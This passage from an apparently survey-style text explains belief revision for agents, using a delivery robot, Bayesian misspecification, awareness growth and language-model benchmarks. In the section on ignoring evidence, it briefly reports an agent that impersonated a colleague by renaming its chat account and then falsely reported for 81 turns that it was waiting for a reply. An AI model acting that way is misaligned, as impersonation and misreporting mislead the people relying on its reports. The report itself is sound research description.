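In each direction, the combined estimate is less certain than the better robot's estimate, but it is reasonably good in both. If the two estimates were independent, covariance intersection would double the variance unnecessarily. But it never understates the uncertainty, however the errors are related, provided that neither robot understated its own. Reinhardt, Noack and colleagues prove in *Minimum Covariance Bounds for the Fusion under Unknown Correlations* that no method gives a tighter guarantee for two estimates when nothing is known about how their errors are related. For three or more estimates, a better method may exist.

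The robots can avoid this loss if they can label their readings. Each reading gets a unique identifier, in addition to the source labels described earlier, and keeps it when a robot passes the reading on. A robot that receives the same identifier twice ignores the second copy. This works well for individual reports such as "closed". It is harder for an estimate that combines thousands of readings, because the robots would have to send the list of identifiers with it.

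### Finding beliefs that escape correction

These faults are hard to notice because the agent's beliefs can still be consistent. The programmer has to look at how the agent obtained and used its observations.

For each door it avoids, the robot should record when it last made an observation that could have shown its belief about the door to be wrong. If it relies on "door 12 is locked" ten times a day but last tried the door a month ago, it should schedule a test.

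The robot should also keep its raw readings, with the position and time it assumed for each. If it finds out at noon that it has been one door off since 9:15, it can reassign the morning's pictures to the right doors. If it stored only sentences such as "door 12 is closed", it would have to discard them and look again.

The programmer can count how many readings in a row the gate rejects. A correctly tuned 95 per cent gate should reject five independent good readings in a row only about once in three million times, so five straight rejections point to a problem with the sensor, the prediction or the assumed variances. The robot can respond by increasing the variance of its prediction and checking another sensor, without assuming that the rejected readings were right.

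An agent that counts the same reading more than once becomes more certain than it should be. For example, if a robot estimates a fixed distance from ten independent range readings, each with a variance of 0.25, and has no other information, the variance of its estimate can't be lower than 0.025. If its filter reports 0.00024, it has probably counted some of the readings repeatedly.

Finally, the robot can test a belief by choosing an action whose result depends on whether the belief is true. If it isn't sure whether the door is 10 m or 13 m away, driving forward one metre won't settle the question by itself, because the filter will then predict 9 m and the sensor will read 12 m, still a difference of three metres. If the robot instead drives slowly for 10 m and looks for the door frame, it will find either the door beside it or another three metres of wall.

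## When the agent's model of the world is incomplete or wrong

Revision keeps an agent's beliefs consistent, but consistent beliefs can still be false. Klassen, McIlraith and Levesque's *Changing Beliefs about Domain Dynamics in the Situation Calculus* describes an agent that tries twice to pick up a cup and once to pick up a dish. After each attempt it senses that it is holding nothing. It concludes that it can't pick up slippery objects, and that the cup and the dish are both slippery. These beliefs explain everything it has observed, but in fact the agent can't pick up anything.

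More failures won't correct the mistake. The agent can't sense whether an object is slippery, so each time it fails with a new object, it can suppose that this one is slippery too.

An agent's world model consists of the states it considers possible and its rules for how those states change and produce percepts. When the agent revises its beliefs, it can only choose among those states. Rakow points out that an autonomous system has access to the truth only through its own observations and beliefs, so even the sentences it treats as knowledge may be false.

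### Missing facts

Suppose the robot has a list of doors that are out of order, and door 12 isn't on it. The robot could conclude that door 12 works, or only that it doesn't know of a fault.

Under the closed-world assumption, which Raymond Reiter named in 1978, an agent treats a basic fact as false if it can't derive it. Under an open-world assumption, it leaves such facts undecided. Most databases use the closed-world assumption because it saves space. For example, a robot in a building with 200 doors and two faults has to store only two sentences, one for each fault.

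The assumption is safe when the list is complete. The robot's list of parcels on board is complete if the robot records every loading and unloading, but the list of faulty doors is complete only if somebody reports every fault promptly. If nobody does, the robot will keep driving to doors that don't work, and may conclude each time that the door has only just broken.

The closed-world assumption can also create a contradiction. If a guard reports that door 12 or door 13 is locked, the robot can derive neither that door 12 is locked nor that door 13 is locked. The assumption therefore makes both sentences false, which contradicts the guard's report.

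A designer can avoid these faults by declaring which lists are complete and leaving everything else open. When the robot infers something from an absence, it should record a justification with an out-list, as in Doyle's system. It will then withdraw "door 12 works" as soon as somebody reports a fault.

An agent can also wrongly treat an unknown fact as true. Claßen and Delgrande (2021), in *An Account of Intensional and Extensional Actions*, give the example of a robot arm with an electromagnet. The arm can lift an iron object only if the current is on, and the agent doesn't know whether it is. After the agent tries to lift the object, it believes that the current is on and the object is in the air, even though it hasn't looked at the result.

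The error comes from a common rule in the situation calculus that an agent, when it acts, discards every situation in which the action was impossible. Here, that leaves only the situations with the current on. Claßen and Delgrande instead keep all the situations and specify that an action has no effect if its conditions don't hold. The agent then believes that either the current is on and the object is up, or the current is off and nothing has moved.

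### Missing possibilities

Bayes' rule multiplies the prior probability of a state by the likelihood of the observation given that state. A state with a prior of zero therefore keeps a probability of zero, whatever the agent observes.

Enough evidence can still raise a very small probability to a substantial one. If the robot assigns a one-in-a-million probability to a wall having been removed by builders, and then gets ten independent readings that are each four times as likely if the wall is gone, the odds rise by a factor of 4¹⁰, or about a million. The robot now puts the probability that the wall is gone at about one half.

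A computer can also turn a small probability into zero by rounding. With the door sensor used earlier, each report of "closed" divides the odds that the door is open by four. If the robot assumes the door doesn't move, after about 540 such reports the probability is too small for the usual number format, and the computer stores it as exactly zero. At ten readings a second, this takes less than a minute. Storing the logarithm of the odds avoids the problem.

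The best-known case of a missing possibility in robotics is the kidnapped robot problem, in which somebody moves a robot without its knowledge. Many robots track their position with a particle filter, which stores a set of guesses instead of a full table of probabilities. Suppose the delivery robot keeps 1,000 guesses. In each cycle it does three things:

1. It moves every guess by the distance its wheels have turned.
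2. It scores every guess by how likely the latest reading would be from that position.
3. It draws 1,000 new guesses from the old ones, choosing those with high scores more often.

After a few minutes, all the guesses lie close to the robot's true position outside door 12. Somebody then carries the robot to door 40. The third step only copies existing guesses, so it cannot create one near door 40. The guesses also stay close together, which makes the robot look certain of its position.

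The scores reveal the problem, because readings from door 40 are unlikely at every position the robot is considering. A common remedy is to keep two running averages of the scores, one that changes quickly and one that changes slowly, and to replace some of the guesses with random positions from the whole map. The share to replace is

max(0, 1 − fast average / slow average)

If the slow average is 0.5 and the fast one has dropped to 0.1, the share is 0.8, so the robot replaces about 800 guesses. In a building with 400 metres of corridor, that is about two per metre. Some will land near door 40, score well, and multiply in the following cycles. The fast average then recovers and the robot stops adding random guesses. A single bad reading has little effect, because it barely moves either average.

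The remedy has limits. A crowd standing around the robot also makes every reading unlikely, so the robot may discard good guesses. If two floors look alike, random guesses on both will score well, and the robot has to keep both groups until it sees something that differs between them. If somebody carries the robot to a building that isn't on its map, no guess will be right.

### When every available hypothesis is wrong

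Suppose the robot is estimating how reliable its door sensor is, and a technician checks 100 readings. The sensor is right 60 per cent of the time, but the robot's designer allowed for only two possibilities, 30 per cent and 80 per cent. The robot starts with even odds between them, and 60 of the 100 readings are right.

Each correct reading multiplies the odds in favour of 80 per cent by 0.8/0.3, and each wrong one multiplies them by 0.2/0.7. The final odds are

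(0.8/0.3)⁶⁰ × (0.2/0.7)⁴⁰ ≈ 6,200 to 1

The robot is almost certain of a false hypothesis. More generally, Berk proved in 1966 that, under certain conditions, a Bayesian agent whose hypotheses are all wrong ends up believing the least bad of them.

*Inconsistency of Bayesian Inference for Misspecified Linear Models* (Grünwald and van Ommen, 2014) explains that the "least bad" hypothesis is the one with the smallest Kullback–Leibler divergence from the truth. This divergence measures how much worse the hypothesis predicts on average than the truth does, scored by the logarithm of the probability given to what happened. It is about 0.10 for the 80 per cent hypothesis and 0.19 for the 30 per cent one. The hypothesis with the smallest divergence isn't always the closest in percentage points. The halfway point between 30 and 80 is 55, but the robot would settle on 30 per cent for any sensor that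 is right less than about 56 per cent of the time.

The false belief then distorts the robot's other beliefs. If it starts with no opinion about a door and gets three reports of "closed", it will give odds of 64 to 1 that the door is closed. For a sensor that is right 60 per cent of the time, the odds should be about 3.4 to 1.

The odds of 6,200 to 1 compare the hypotheses only with each other, so the designer should also check whether the favoured hypothesis fits the data. A sensor that was right 80 per cent of the time would get 60 or fewer readings right out of 100 only about four times in a million. The best fix here is to let the robot consider more hypotheses. If it considered every rate from 0 to 100 per cent, it would settle on one near 60 per cent.

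When the designer can't list better hypotheses, another option is tempered updating, which gives each reading less weight. The agent raises the likelihood to a power η, called the learning rate, before applying Bayes' rule. With η = 1 this is ordinary Bayesian updating, and with η = 0 the agent's beliefs never change. With η = 0.25, the robot's odds after 100 readings would be about 9 to 1 instead of 6,200 to 1. Tempering doesn't supply the right answer, though, so it only slows the robot's move towards the wrong one. After 400 readings in the same proportions, the odds would still reach 6,200 to 1.

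Tempering is more useful where ordinary updating fails to find the best available hypothesis. Grünwald and van Ommen created such a case with simulated data. About half their points had a random horizontal position and a height of zero plus noise, and the other half lay at exactly (0, 0). The learner could choose a flat line or increasingly complicated curves, but it assumed that the noise was the same everywhere. The flat line was the best available answer, but ordinary Bayesian updating led the learner to favor the curves, and more complicated ones as the data grew.

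The points at (0, 0) caused the failure, although they lay exactly on the right line. When Grünwald and van Ommen left them out, ordinary updating worked well. A robot could produce similar data if its range sensor were exact at the charging dock and noisy in the corridors, but its model assumed the same noise level everywhere.

Grünwald and van Ommen's method, SafeBayes, chooses the learning rate from the data. In one example with 100 points, it chose a rate of about 0.4 and predicted much better than ordinary updating. When the model was correct, it did hardly any worse than ordinary updating. However, the best rate depends on the unknown truth, and choosing it by Bayes' rule didn't work. Of the four versions of SafeBayes they tested, one performed poorly and none of the others was clearly best. The method improves only certain kinds of prediction, such as those judged by squared error.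 Grünwald and van Ommen say that whether real data cause the same failure needs further study.

Tempering also affects how accurately an agent states its uncertainty. *A comparison of learning rate selection methods in generalized Bayesian inference* (2020) examines how well different methods of choosing the learning rate produce 95 per cent ranges that contain the true value 95 per cent of the time.

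### Actions and sensors that fail

A rule such as "pressing the button opens the door" is usually right but sometimes fails. A designer can model these failures by ranking actions as well as states, as in the example of the bitten cookie. *Belief Change in the Context of Fallible Actions and Observations* (Hunter and Delgrande, 2006) uses such rankings for actions that fail. *Belief Revision with Sensing and Fallible Actions* (Delgrande and Levesque) covers the case of an agent that pushes the wrong button without noticing.

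Claßen and Delgrande divide each action into a part that the agent chooses and a part that nature determines. When an agent flips a coin, it chooses which coin to flip, and nature determines the result. Heads and tails have rank 0, a failed flip has rank 1, and a coin that lands on its side has rank 2. If the agent tries to push switch 3 in a row of switches, it may push switch 5 instead. The rank of that outcome is the distance between the two switches, which is 2.

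Sensors work the same way. Suppose a light sensor's correct reading has rank 0 and a temporary error has rank 1. The agent starts with no belief about whether the light is on, and the sensor then reports "off", "on" and "on".

| Reports so far | Rank of "light on" | Rank of "light off" | What the agent believes |
|---|---|---|---|
| off | 1 | 0 | The light is off |
| off, on | 1 | 1 | Undecided |
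| off, on, on | 1 | 2 | The light is on, and the first report was wrong |

Because the agent ranks whole histories, it corrects its belief about the first report as well as its belief about the light. Ranking histories also gives another solution to the litmus-paper problem. In Claßen and Delgrande's *Projection of Belief in the Presence of Nondeterministic Actions and Fallible Sensing*, the agent gives rank 1 to the paper being plain and rank 2 to the sensor wrongly reporting white. When it dips the paper and the sensor reports white, it concludes that the paper was never litmus. Unlike the agent in Hunter and Delgrande's method, it doesn't have to revise its initial beliefs, because it has kept the less plausible histories.

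The designer must specify every kind of failure in advance. The 2021 version covers temporary errors but leaves persistent faults to future work, so a sensor stuck at "on" would mislead the agent, like the smeared sensor described earlier.

### Percepts the agent has no words for

Suppose builders replace door 12 with a revolving door. The robot's language has only "open" and "closed", so its image software reports "closed" when a panel blocks the view and "open" when one doesn't. The robot will record the door opening and closing all day, and plans based on either belief will fail. It can't state the right hypothesis, so it can't give that hypothesis even a small probability.

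When an agent becomes aware of new possibilities, philosophers and economists call this awareness growth. *Dynamic Awareness* (2020) separates it from ordinary learning. An agent that hears "door 12 is a revolving door" first becomes aware of the sentence and then learns that it is true. Conditioning covers only the second step, so the agent needs another rule for the first.

Karni and Vierø (2010), in *Reverse Bayesianism*, propose that the agent keep the ratios between its old probabilities. If A and B are possibilities it already knew about, P is its old probability function and P⁺ its new one, then

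P⁺(A) / P⁺(B) = P(A) / P(B)

Suppose the robot gave "open" a probability of 0.9 and "closed" 0.1, and it now adds "revolving" with a probability of 0.2. It scales the others down to 0.72 and 0.08, so "open" is still nine times as likely as "closed". The rule gets its name because conditioning undoes the change. If the robot learns that the door isn't a revolving door, it returns to 0.9 and 0.1. The rule doesn't determine how much probability the new possibility should get.

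Karni and Vierø apply the same idea to possibilities that an agent could describe but had ruled out. French doctors in Panama stood the legs of hospital beds in bowls of water to keep ants away, and mosquitoes carrying yellow fever bred in the water. The doctors knew about both water and the fever but didn't consider that the water could lead to the fever. Conditioning can't raise the probability of such a possibility above zero, but reverse Bayesianism lets the agent give it some probability by reducing all the others in proportion. *Predicting the Unpredictable under Subjective Expected Utility* (2024) extends the rule to an agent that examines objects one after another and sometimes finds a new kind.

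The rule often seems right. In an example from Steele and Stefánsson's *Belief Revision for Growing Awareness*, someone thinks tonight's film is twice as likely to be in German as in French, and expects a thriller or a comedy. She then realises that it might be a drama. This seems to give her no reason to change her view about the language.

But suppose she also knows that the cinema's dramas are always French. If she gives "drama" a probability of 0.3, the probability of a French film rises from 0.33 to about 0.53, making French more likely than German. Steele and Stefánsson conclude that reverse Bayesianism isn't a general requirement of rationality. They argue that a new possibility can change how the agent understands the old ones, so there is no general way to tell which beliefs it leaves unchanged. *Unforeseen Evidence* (2019) also notes that becoming aware of something is often itself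 informative. For example, a robot that discovers one revolving door has reason to suspect that builders have changed other doors too.

Mahtani (2020), in *Awareness growth and dispositional attitudes*, attacks the rule with two cases that have the same structure. In one, you are staying in a flat with Bob, who is a tenant, and his landlord. You hear singing in the shower and think each of them equally likely to be the singer. Then you realise that there may be another tenant. In the other case, somebody is about to toss a fair coin, and you think the tails side always shows a lion. Then you realise that some coins show Stonehenge instead. Reasonable probabilities might be:

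| | Old alternative | Known version | New version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Singer, before | Landlord 0.5 | Bob 0.5 | |
| Singer, after | Landlord 0.33 | Bob 0.33 | Other tenant 0.33 |
| Coin, before | Heads 0.5 | Lion 0.5 | |
| Coin, after | Heads 0.5 | Lion 0.4 | Stonehenge 0.1 |

Before the change, "a tenant is singing" had the same probability as "Bob is singing". If the rule covers every pair of sentences, these two must stay equal, which leaves no probability that the other tenant is singing when Bob is not. The same argument leaves no probability for Stonehenge.

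Steele and Stefánsson suggest keeping a ratio only when the new possibility is irrelevant to the choice between the two old ones. This works for the singer, since it keeps the landlord and Bob equal and lets the probability of a tenant rise. For the fair coin, it would keep heads and the lion equal, so the probability of heads would fall below 0.5. Mahtani argues that no restriction of the rule will give the right answer in both cases, because the cases differ in the attitudes the agent already had towards things it hadn't thought of.

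The usual arguments for Bayesian rules don't settle the dispute. Pettigrew (2022), in *How should your beliefs change when your awareness grows*, finds that arguments which all support the same rule for new evidence support several different rules for new awareness, some of which seem too weak and others too strong. De Canson, in *The Nature of Awareness Growth*, holds that ordinary Bayesianism needs no amending and suits awareness growth particularly well. De Canson rejects the argument, which many philosophers had assumed, that ordinary Bayesianism would have to rely on a catch-all, such as "something else", and that catch-alls are defective.

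A catch-all also lets the robot notice that it lacks a word. Suppose it gives "open" a prior of 0.90, "closed" 0.05 and "something else" 0.05. A picture of the revolving door has a likelihood of 0.001 if the door is open, 0.002 if it is closed and 0.05 if it is something else. The probability of "something else" rises to about 0.71, and the robot can ask a person what it is looking at. The weak point is the likelihood of 0.05, because the designer has to guess how likely a picture is for a kind of door that nobody has described.

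New vocabulary can also disrupt an agent's goals. An agent's ontology is the set of things and states its model describes. In *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems*, Peter de Blanc (2011) considers an agent that replaces its ontology while its goals still refer to the old one. Suppose the robot must leave parcels in zone 3 of a four-zone corridor, and its new map divides the same corridor into eight zones. The robot has to work out where the old zone 3 is on the new map before it can plan a delivery.

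De Blanc's method looks for a possibly uncertain translation between the two models that makes the effects of each action as similar as possible in both. If driving forward takes the robot from zone 2 to zone 3 in the old model, it should also take the robot between the matching parts of the new one. The robot can then use the translation to express its goal in the new model. But if the robot's actions have exactly the same effects in two rooms of the new model, this comparison can't determine which room the old goal referred to.

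### When to revise the rules

An agent that follows Gärdenfors's idea about entrenchment gives up a single fact before a general rule. This is sensible when the two conflict once, but if such conflicts keep occurring, the agent can keep a false rule indefinitely.

In the method of Klassen and colleagues, the agent revises its beliefs by adding up the weights of the assumptions in each explanation and believing the explanation with the lowest total. Assuming a one-time failure adds 2, assuming that the agent can never pick up a particular object adds 3, and assuming that slippery things can't be picked up adds 4.

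| Failures so far | Best explanation | Best alternative |
|---|---|---|
| Cup once | It was a one-time failure (2) | This cup can't be picked up (3) |
| Cup twice | This cup can't be picked up (3) | Two one-time failures, or slippery things can't be picked up (4) |
| Cup twice, dish once | Slippery things can't be picked up (4) | This cup can't be picked up, and the dish was a one-time failure (5) |

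The delivery robot can treat its rule *o → c*, "if the door is open, the route is clear", in the same way. Suppose each wrong door record has rank 1 and a false rule has rank 3. Blaming the records gives a lower total rank than blaming the rule for the first two conflicts, and the totals are equal at the third. At the fourth, the robot should give up the rule. This works only if it remembers the earlier conflicts. If it settles each one separately, it will compare 1 with 3 every time and never question the rule.

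The robot should also count the trips that succeed. If it expects something to block an open doorway on 5 per cent of trips, four blocked routes in 10,000 trips are no reason to change the rule. But if four of only ten trips are blocked, the rule, or at least the 5 per cent, is probably wrong, because at that rate so many blockages would occur in only about one in a thousand sets of ten trips.

What the conflicts have in common suggests where to look:

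| Pattern of conflicts | What to check first |
|---|---|
| One sensor, many doors | The sensor and its model |
| One door, several sensors | The facts about that door, or an exception to the rule for it |
| One rule, many doors and sensors | The rule |
| Readings that fit no hypothesis | The list of possible states, or the vocabulary |

The designer shouldn't decide the answer in advance, as Schiaparelli's designers did when they assumed that any conflict must come from the radar.

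Before replacing a rule, the robot should test it in a case where the facts aren't in doubt. If a person confirms that door 12 is open and the route is still blocked, a wrong door record can't be the reason. The agent that blames slippery objects could try a rough wooden block. If it can't lift the block either, it has to look for a fault in its gripper.

The robot should then test the new rule on its stored readings, including those from trips where the old rule worked. "The route is never clear" would explain every blocked corridor, but not the hundreds of times the robot drove through. "If the door is open and no trolley is in the doorway, the route is clear" could explain both. Klassen and colleagues acknowledge that the designer has to anticipate such exceptions. An agent built on a language model may be able to write new exceptions itself, but a robot with a fixed list should report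 the conflict to a person when no exception on the list fits.

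## Belief revision in agents built on language models

Suppose a language model now runs the delivery robot. A language model is a program that has learned from a huge amount of text to predict what comes next. The robot's software sends the model sensor readings, messages from other robots and a list of parcels, and the model writes what the robot should do. This agent can state almost any belief, including "door 12 is now a revolving door", which the robot in the previous section could not express. But it has no belief base in the usual sense and no separate function for revising one.

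### Where the beliefs are

The agent's beliefs are in three places:

- The model's weights, the billions of numbers that training adjusts. These contain general beliefs, such as that robots can't drive through closed doors.
- The context, which is the text the model is reading at the moment. It includes instructions, recent observations and the model's own earlier answers.
- Stored notes, which the agent saves in a file or database. Before the model answers, other software looks for notes that resemble the question and copies them into the context.

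None of the three has a built-in consistency check or a record of justifications. The notes can contain both "door 12 is open" from Monday and "builders have bricked up door 12" from Tuesday. A programmer can ask the model to look for contradictions, but its reply is also a prediction and may be wrong.

Beliefs stored in a language model's weights are hard to change one at a time. Model editing tries to do this by adjusting selected weights. *BeliefShift* (Myakala, Agrawal and Manche, 2026) describes a 2024 critique by Peter Hase and colleagues, who argued that editing methods didn't keep a model's beliefs consistent or limit a change to the relevant beliefs.

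Later work has found a similar problem with ordinary training. Park and Choi (2026), in *Lifted State Hypothesis in Large Language Models*, taught models a broad arithmetic rule but left one group of cases out of the examples. The models often applied the rule to that group too. Park and Choi then taught them that the group was an exception, while repeating the earlier examples. The models often changed their answers to other cases too, whether they learned the exception through retraining or from examples in the context. Similarly, a robot that learns open fire doors are often blocked might start to avoid ordinary open doors.

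### When the evidence for a conclusion is withdrawn

In 2024, Bryan Wilie and colleagues introduced Belief-R, a test of whether models correctly keep or revise a conclusion when they receive new premises. *Do Language Models Rethink After Retraction?* (Park, Lim and Choi, 2026) studied what happens when a premise is taken away.

In the simplest task, a model must choose the candidate who has priority or, if nobody does, the one with the highest score. In one example, A scores 7, B scores 9 and C scores 5, and B has priority. After the model answers, the researchers withdraw the statement that B has priority and ask again. The correct answer is still B, because B has the highest score. In other cases, the candidate with priority has a lower score than someone else, so the answer should change.

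This is a contraction, since the withdrawal doesn't imply that B lacks priority. A truth maintenance system would keep "choose B" because that conclusion has a second justification. A language model still has the withdrawn sentence and its own first answer in its context, and nothing forces it to work out the answer again.

The researchers tested ten models: Qwen3 (4, 14 and 32 billion parameters), Gemma 3 (4, 12 and 27 billion), Llama 3.1 8B, Mistral 7B v0.3, OLMo 2 7B and OLMo 3 7B. They also adapted three existing sets of reasoning problems. The table gives average accuracy as a percentage, with the results after brief written reasoning in brackets.

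| Task | Before withdrawal | After, if the answer should stay | After, if it should change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Priority | 100.0 | 46.7 (74.5) | 93.1 (91.8) |
| bAbI (tracking changes over time) | 76.1 | 64.5 (79.8) | 56.4 (80.1) |
| FOLIO (logic) | 63.1 | 30.9 (53.5) | 81.3 (80.9) |
| ProofWriter (logic) | 52.7 | 28.6 (41.2) | 42.3 (58.4) |

The 93.1 per cent is less impressive than it looks, because a model could get every one of those cases right by ruling out the candidate who has lost priority and choosing the best of the others. That rule would give the wrong answer in every case where the answer should stay the same. Some of the models' written reasoning seems to follow it. The averages also hide large differences between models. When the answer should have stayed the same, Llama 3.1 8B was right 91.1 per cent of the time and Qwen3-14B only 17.1 per cent.

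Telling five of the models to review the remaining evidence raised accuracy on answers that should stay the same by only 3.2 percentage points on average. Retraining them on examples of the same task raised it by 31.5 to 53.2 points, depending on the task. But models retrained only on the priority task gained 2.0 to 6.0 points on the other three, so they may have learned that task more than how to recheck evidence in general.

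All ten models are fairly small, and larger ones may behave differently. *The Memory Trust Gap* (2026) finds that reliance on outdated evidence depends on model size even between 0.6 and 8 billion parameters.

### Notes that are out of date

A user tells an assistant that he cycles to work every day. Months later he mentions that he has broken his leg, and then he asks for a commuting plan. Nothing he said contradicts the old note directly, but the assistant shouldn't suggest cycling. Chao, Bai and colleagues (2026), in *STALE*, built 400 scenarios of this kind and hid them in conversation histories of up to 150,000 tokens (words or parts of words). They asked three questions about each:

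- a direct one, such as "does the user still cycle to work?"
- one that assumes the old belief, such as a request for a maintenance plan "since the user rides a bike every day"
- a practical one that mentions neither fact, such as a request for a commuting plan.

The table averages their results over two kinds of scenario, one where the new observation concerns the same fact as the old one and one where it concerns a different fact, as the broken leg does.

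| System | Direct | Assumes the old belief | Practical | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 80.5% | 22.0% | 63.0% | 55.2% |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 59.0% | 3.8% | 31.0% | 31.3% |
| GPT-5.4 | 22.0% | 2.0% | 23.0% | 15.7% |
| GPT-4o mini | 19.8% | 0.0% | 6.3% | 8.7% |
| GPT-4o mini with CUPMem | 90.0% | 76.5% | 37.5% | 68.0% |

Even the best model usually accepted an outdated belief when the question presupposed it. These failures were only partly due to missing information. Chao and colleagues examined LightMem, a system that stores notes for a model. For the first two kinds of question, it retrieved the new evidence 77.5 per cent of the time. When that evidence first arrived, the three notes LightMem recalled included the old one in 60.5 per cent of cases, but it judged that only 3.3 per cent of those old notes needed updating. The consistency check, part of this report's first step,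 therefore usually failed even when LightMem had both the old note and the new evidence.

An agent can also revise one belief but miss another in the same update. In an example from *KEEPER* (2026), an agent's notes place it in a bathroom and describe a metal pot containing an unknown substance. The agent then observes that it is in a kitchen and that the pot is empty. The new notes correct the room but keep the claim about the pot, which stays there even after the agent sees the empty pot several more times.

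Some of the revisions that STALE counts as correct are debatable. In one scenario, a user who has got used to life in Portland later finds a bark scorpion in a boot, after dry heat has driven it indoors. The benchmark counts this as showing that the user no longer lives in Portland, but the user could be on holiday. Asking the user would be more sensible than silently changing the address.

Newer models have produced better results, but in combination with checking software. In *When Memory Updates but Behavior Does Not*, Sun and He (2026) used Claude Sonnet 5 to write answers and GPT-5.5 to help find and repair outdated assumptions. Their system scored 73.6 per cent on STALE, compared with 68.6 per cent for their earlier version. *TRACE* (2026), which manages the validity of stored memories, reports about 90 per cent with a Gemini model on two of the three groups of harder scenarios. *When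 Personal Memory Has No Single Answer* (2026) finds that five models, including Claude Sonnet 5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, still recognise conflicting memories more reliably than they act on them.

Agents also ignore evidence within a single task. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (Wang, Wen and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent that had to ask a colleague, Alex Turner, where some files were. It renamed its own chat account "Alex Turner", sent the question to somebody else, and then reported for 81 turns that it was waiting for a reply. Of 95 other failed runs from six systems, 72 per cent contained evidence that the agents were mistaken before the failure, and in 88 per cent of those no agent acted on it. Claude, another language model, read and classified the runs. Because all the runs had failed, the figures don't show how often agents ignore evidence in general.

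### When new data move beliefs too far

Akke, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Sequential Decision Making Under Uncertainty in Biochemical Domains*, found the opposite fault. They asked GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 4.6, Kimi 2.5, Qwen3.5 and GLM-4.7 to search for the best protein, catalyst or reaction conditions in seven datasets, each with about 300 to 159,000 combinations. In each of ten rounds, a model chose a few combinations and received their test results. Some prompts gave the real chemical names, some replaced them with labels, and some disguised the whole problem as a choice among things like cars and birds.

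The researchers needed a way to recognise overreaction without knowing what the models should believe. They used a property of Bayesian conditioning, that an agent can't predict in which direction its own belief will move on average. Take the robot that gives an open door a probability of 0.95 and has a sensor that is right 80 per cent of the time. It expects a "closed" report with probability 0.23, which would lower its belief to 0.83, and an "open" report with probability 0.77, which would raise it to 0.99. The average is

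0.23 × 0.83 + 0.77 × 0.99 ≈ 0.95

which is where it started. A robot that ignored its prior and moved to 0.2 or 0.8 would end up at 0.66 on average. If an agent's high probabilities tend to fall after new data and its low ones tend to rise, it is overreacting. If they tend to become more extreme, it is entrenched, meaning that it drifts further towards what it already believed.

Akke and colleagues used another language model to estimate the five models' beliefs from their written reasoning, and made a second estimate from the combinations each model chose. Errors in these estimates can look like overreaction, because an estimate that is too high by chance will probably be followed by a lower one, even if the belief hasn't changed. After correcting for this, the researchers still found overreaction in all five models and with every type of prompt. The first results moved beliefs about three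 times as far as later ones.

The models also kept choosing combinations close to those they had already tested, although 92 per cent of their reasoning mentioned exploring. They searched more widely when the researchers removed the earlier results from the context and let the models use the data only through a statistical tool, but this had no clear effect on their scores. On average, none of the setups beat the best statistical method.

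### Whether the findings conflict

Most of these results concern different parts of revision. In STALE and the failed runs, the agent has to notice that an observation bears on an older belief. In the retraction experiment, a message points out the withdrawn premise, and the model has to work out what still supports its conclusion. In the chemistry experiment, the new results are obviously relevant, and the model has to judge how far to change its beliefs. GPT-5.4 scored 15.7 per cent on STALE and overreacted to chemical data, so the same model can revise too little in one task and too much in another.

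The results on entrenchment conflict more directly. *Martingale Score* (2025) introduced the measure of predictable movement that Akke and colleagues corrected. Akke and colleagues report that the earlier work found models drifting back towards their prior beliefs when forecasting events and reviewing papers. They attribute the difference to those models reasoning at length without a stream of new data, while the chemistry models received results every round. This is plausible, but they didn't test it directly by varying the amount of data within one task.

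In *Large language models exhibit unreliable updating of clinical judgment* (2026), a model estimated the risk that patients would need a ventilator. When the researchers made the breathing measurements worse, its estimate rose in at least 97 per cent of cases, and rose more for larger changes. But it responded unequally to worsening and improving evidence. *Why Do LLMs Struggle in Strategic Play?* (2026) finds that when models play games against an opponent of unknown type, their updates become less Bayesian as play continues.

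### Changing a belief only on evidence

One remedy is to store the belief state outside the model. *Preregistered Belief Revision Contracts* (Alqithami, 2026) describes a router, which is separate software that stores a probability for each possible answer. Before the discussion starts, the designer writes a contract that lists which kinds of evidence permit which changes. Evidence must be something the router can check, such as a tool's output or a passage from an approved source.

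If three agents tell the robot's model that door 12 is closed and none attaches a picture, the router may make the robot less confident that the door is open, but it won't change the leading answer or raise the highest probability. This limit prevents agents from changing one another's beliefs by repetition or confident wording. It also carries out the third step of revision, deciding whether to believe an observation.

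In a test with 3,000 cases and no valid evidence, the router kept the original answers, as its rules require. On 200 scientific claims with evidence available, accuracy was 53.0 per cent with the contract and 49.0 per cent without it. The contract corrected 20 wrong answers and made 12 right ones wrong, a difference that chance could easily produce. Simply giving the model the relevant passages raised accuracy to 61.5 per cent.

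The router can confirm that a passage came from an approved source, but not that the passage is true or supports the answer attached to it. It also controls only the official belief state, so the model may still reason from information outside that state.

### Passing alternatives to the next step

Agents often divide a task into steps and pass only the result of each step to the next. If an agent concludes in the first step that a door is closed, it may treat this as certain in the second. Passing on a confidence of 60 per cent is better, but it still leaves out what else might be true.

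*LProp* (Shi, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) instead passes on a list of candidate answers, each with a weight and a compact record of the model's internal activity. A small trained program then adjusts the weights as evidence arrives. For example, the first step might give "the door is closed" 0.6, "a trolley is in the way" 0.3 and "something else" 0.1. If the program multiplies these weights by 0.2, 2 and 1 after a new picture arrives, they total 0.82. Dividing by that total gives about 0.15, 0.73 and 0.12, so the trolley is now the most likely answer.

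In tests with Qwen3-8B and Mistral 7B v0.3 on four sets of questions, LProp had the best answer scores in all eight combinations and used the fewest tokens. On one set of yes-or-no questions, Qwen3-8B scored 0.83 with LProp and 0.79 with the next best method.

LProp keeps the less plausible alternatives, which helps with the last step of revision, preparing for the next percept. But the list of candidates stays fixed. A category for other answers can show that an answer is missing from the list, but the program can't name it. The adjustments also come from training on questions with known answers, so nothing checks whether a particular adjustment is right.

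### Testing rules before using them

EvoBelief, a system by Wang, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *EvoBelief*, revises an agent's rules about its environment while leaving the language model unchanged. Each rule has the form

*C* ∧ *A* ⇒ *Y*

which means that if condition *C* holds and the agent does *A*, it will observe *Y*. A rule goes through several stages:

1. When a prediction fails, or the agent lacks information it needs for a decision, the system proposes one or more rules as hypotheses.
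2. It tests them on later observations or with experiments, having fixed in advance which results would count for or against each.
3. It lets a rule guide predictions and plans only after the rule has enough support from separate tests and situations.
4. If a counterexample appears, it narrows the rule to the cases that the remaining evidence supports. A rule with too little support left loses its influence but can regain it. The system retires a rule when repeated counterexamples leave it with no support.

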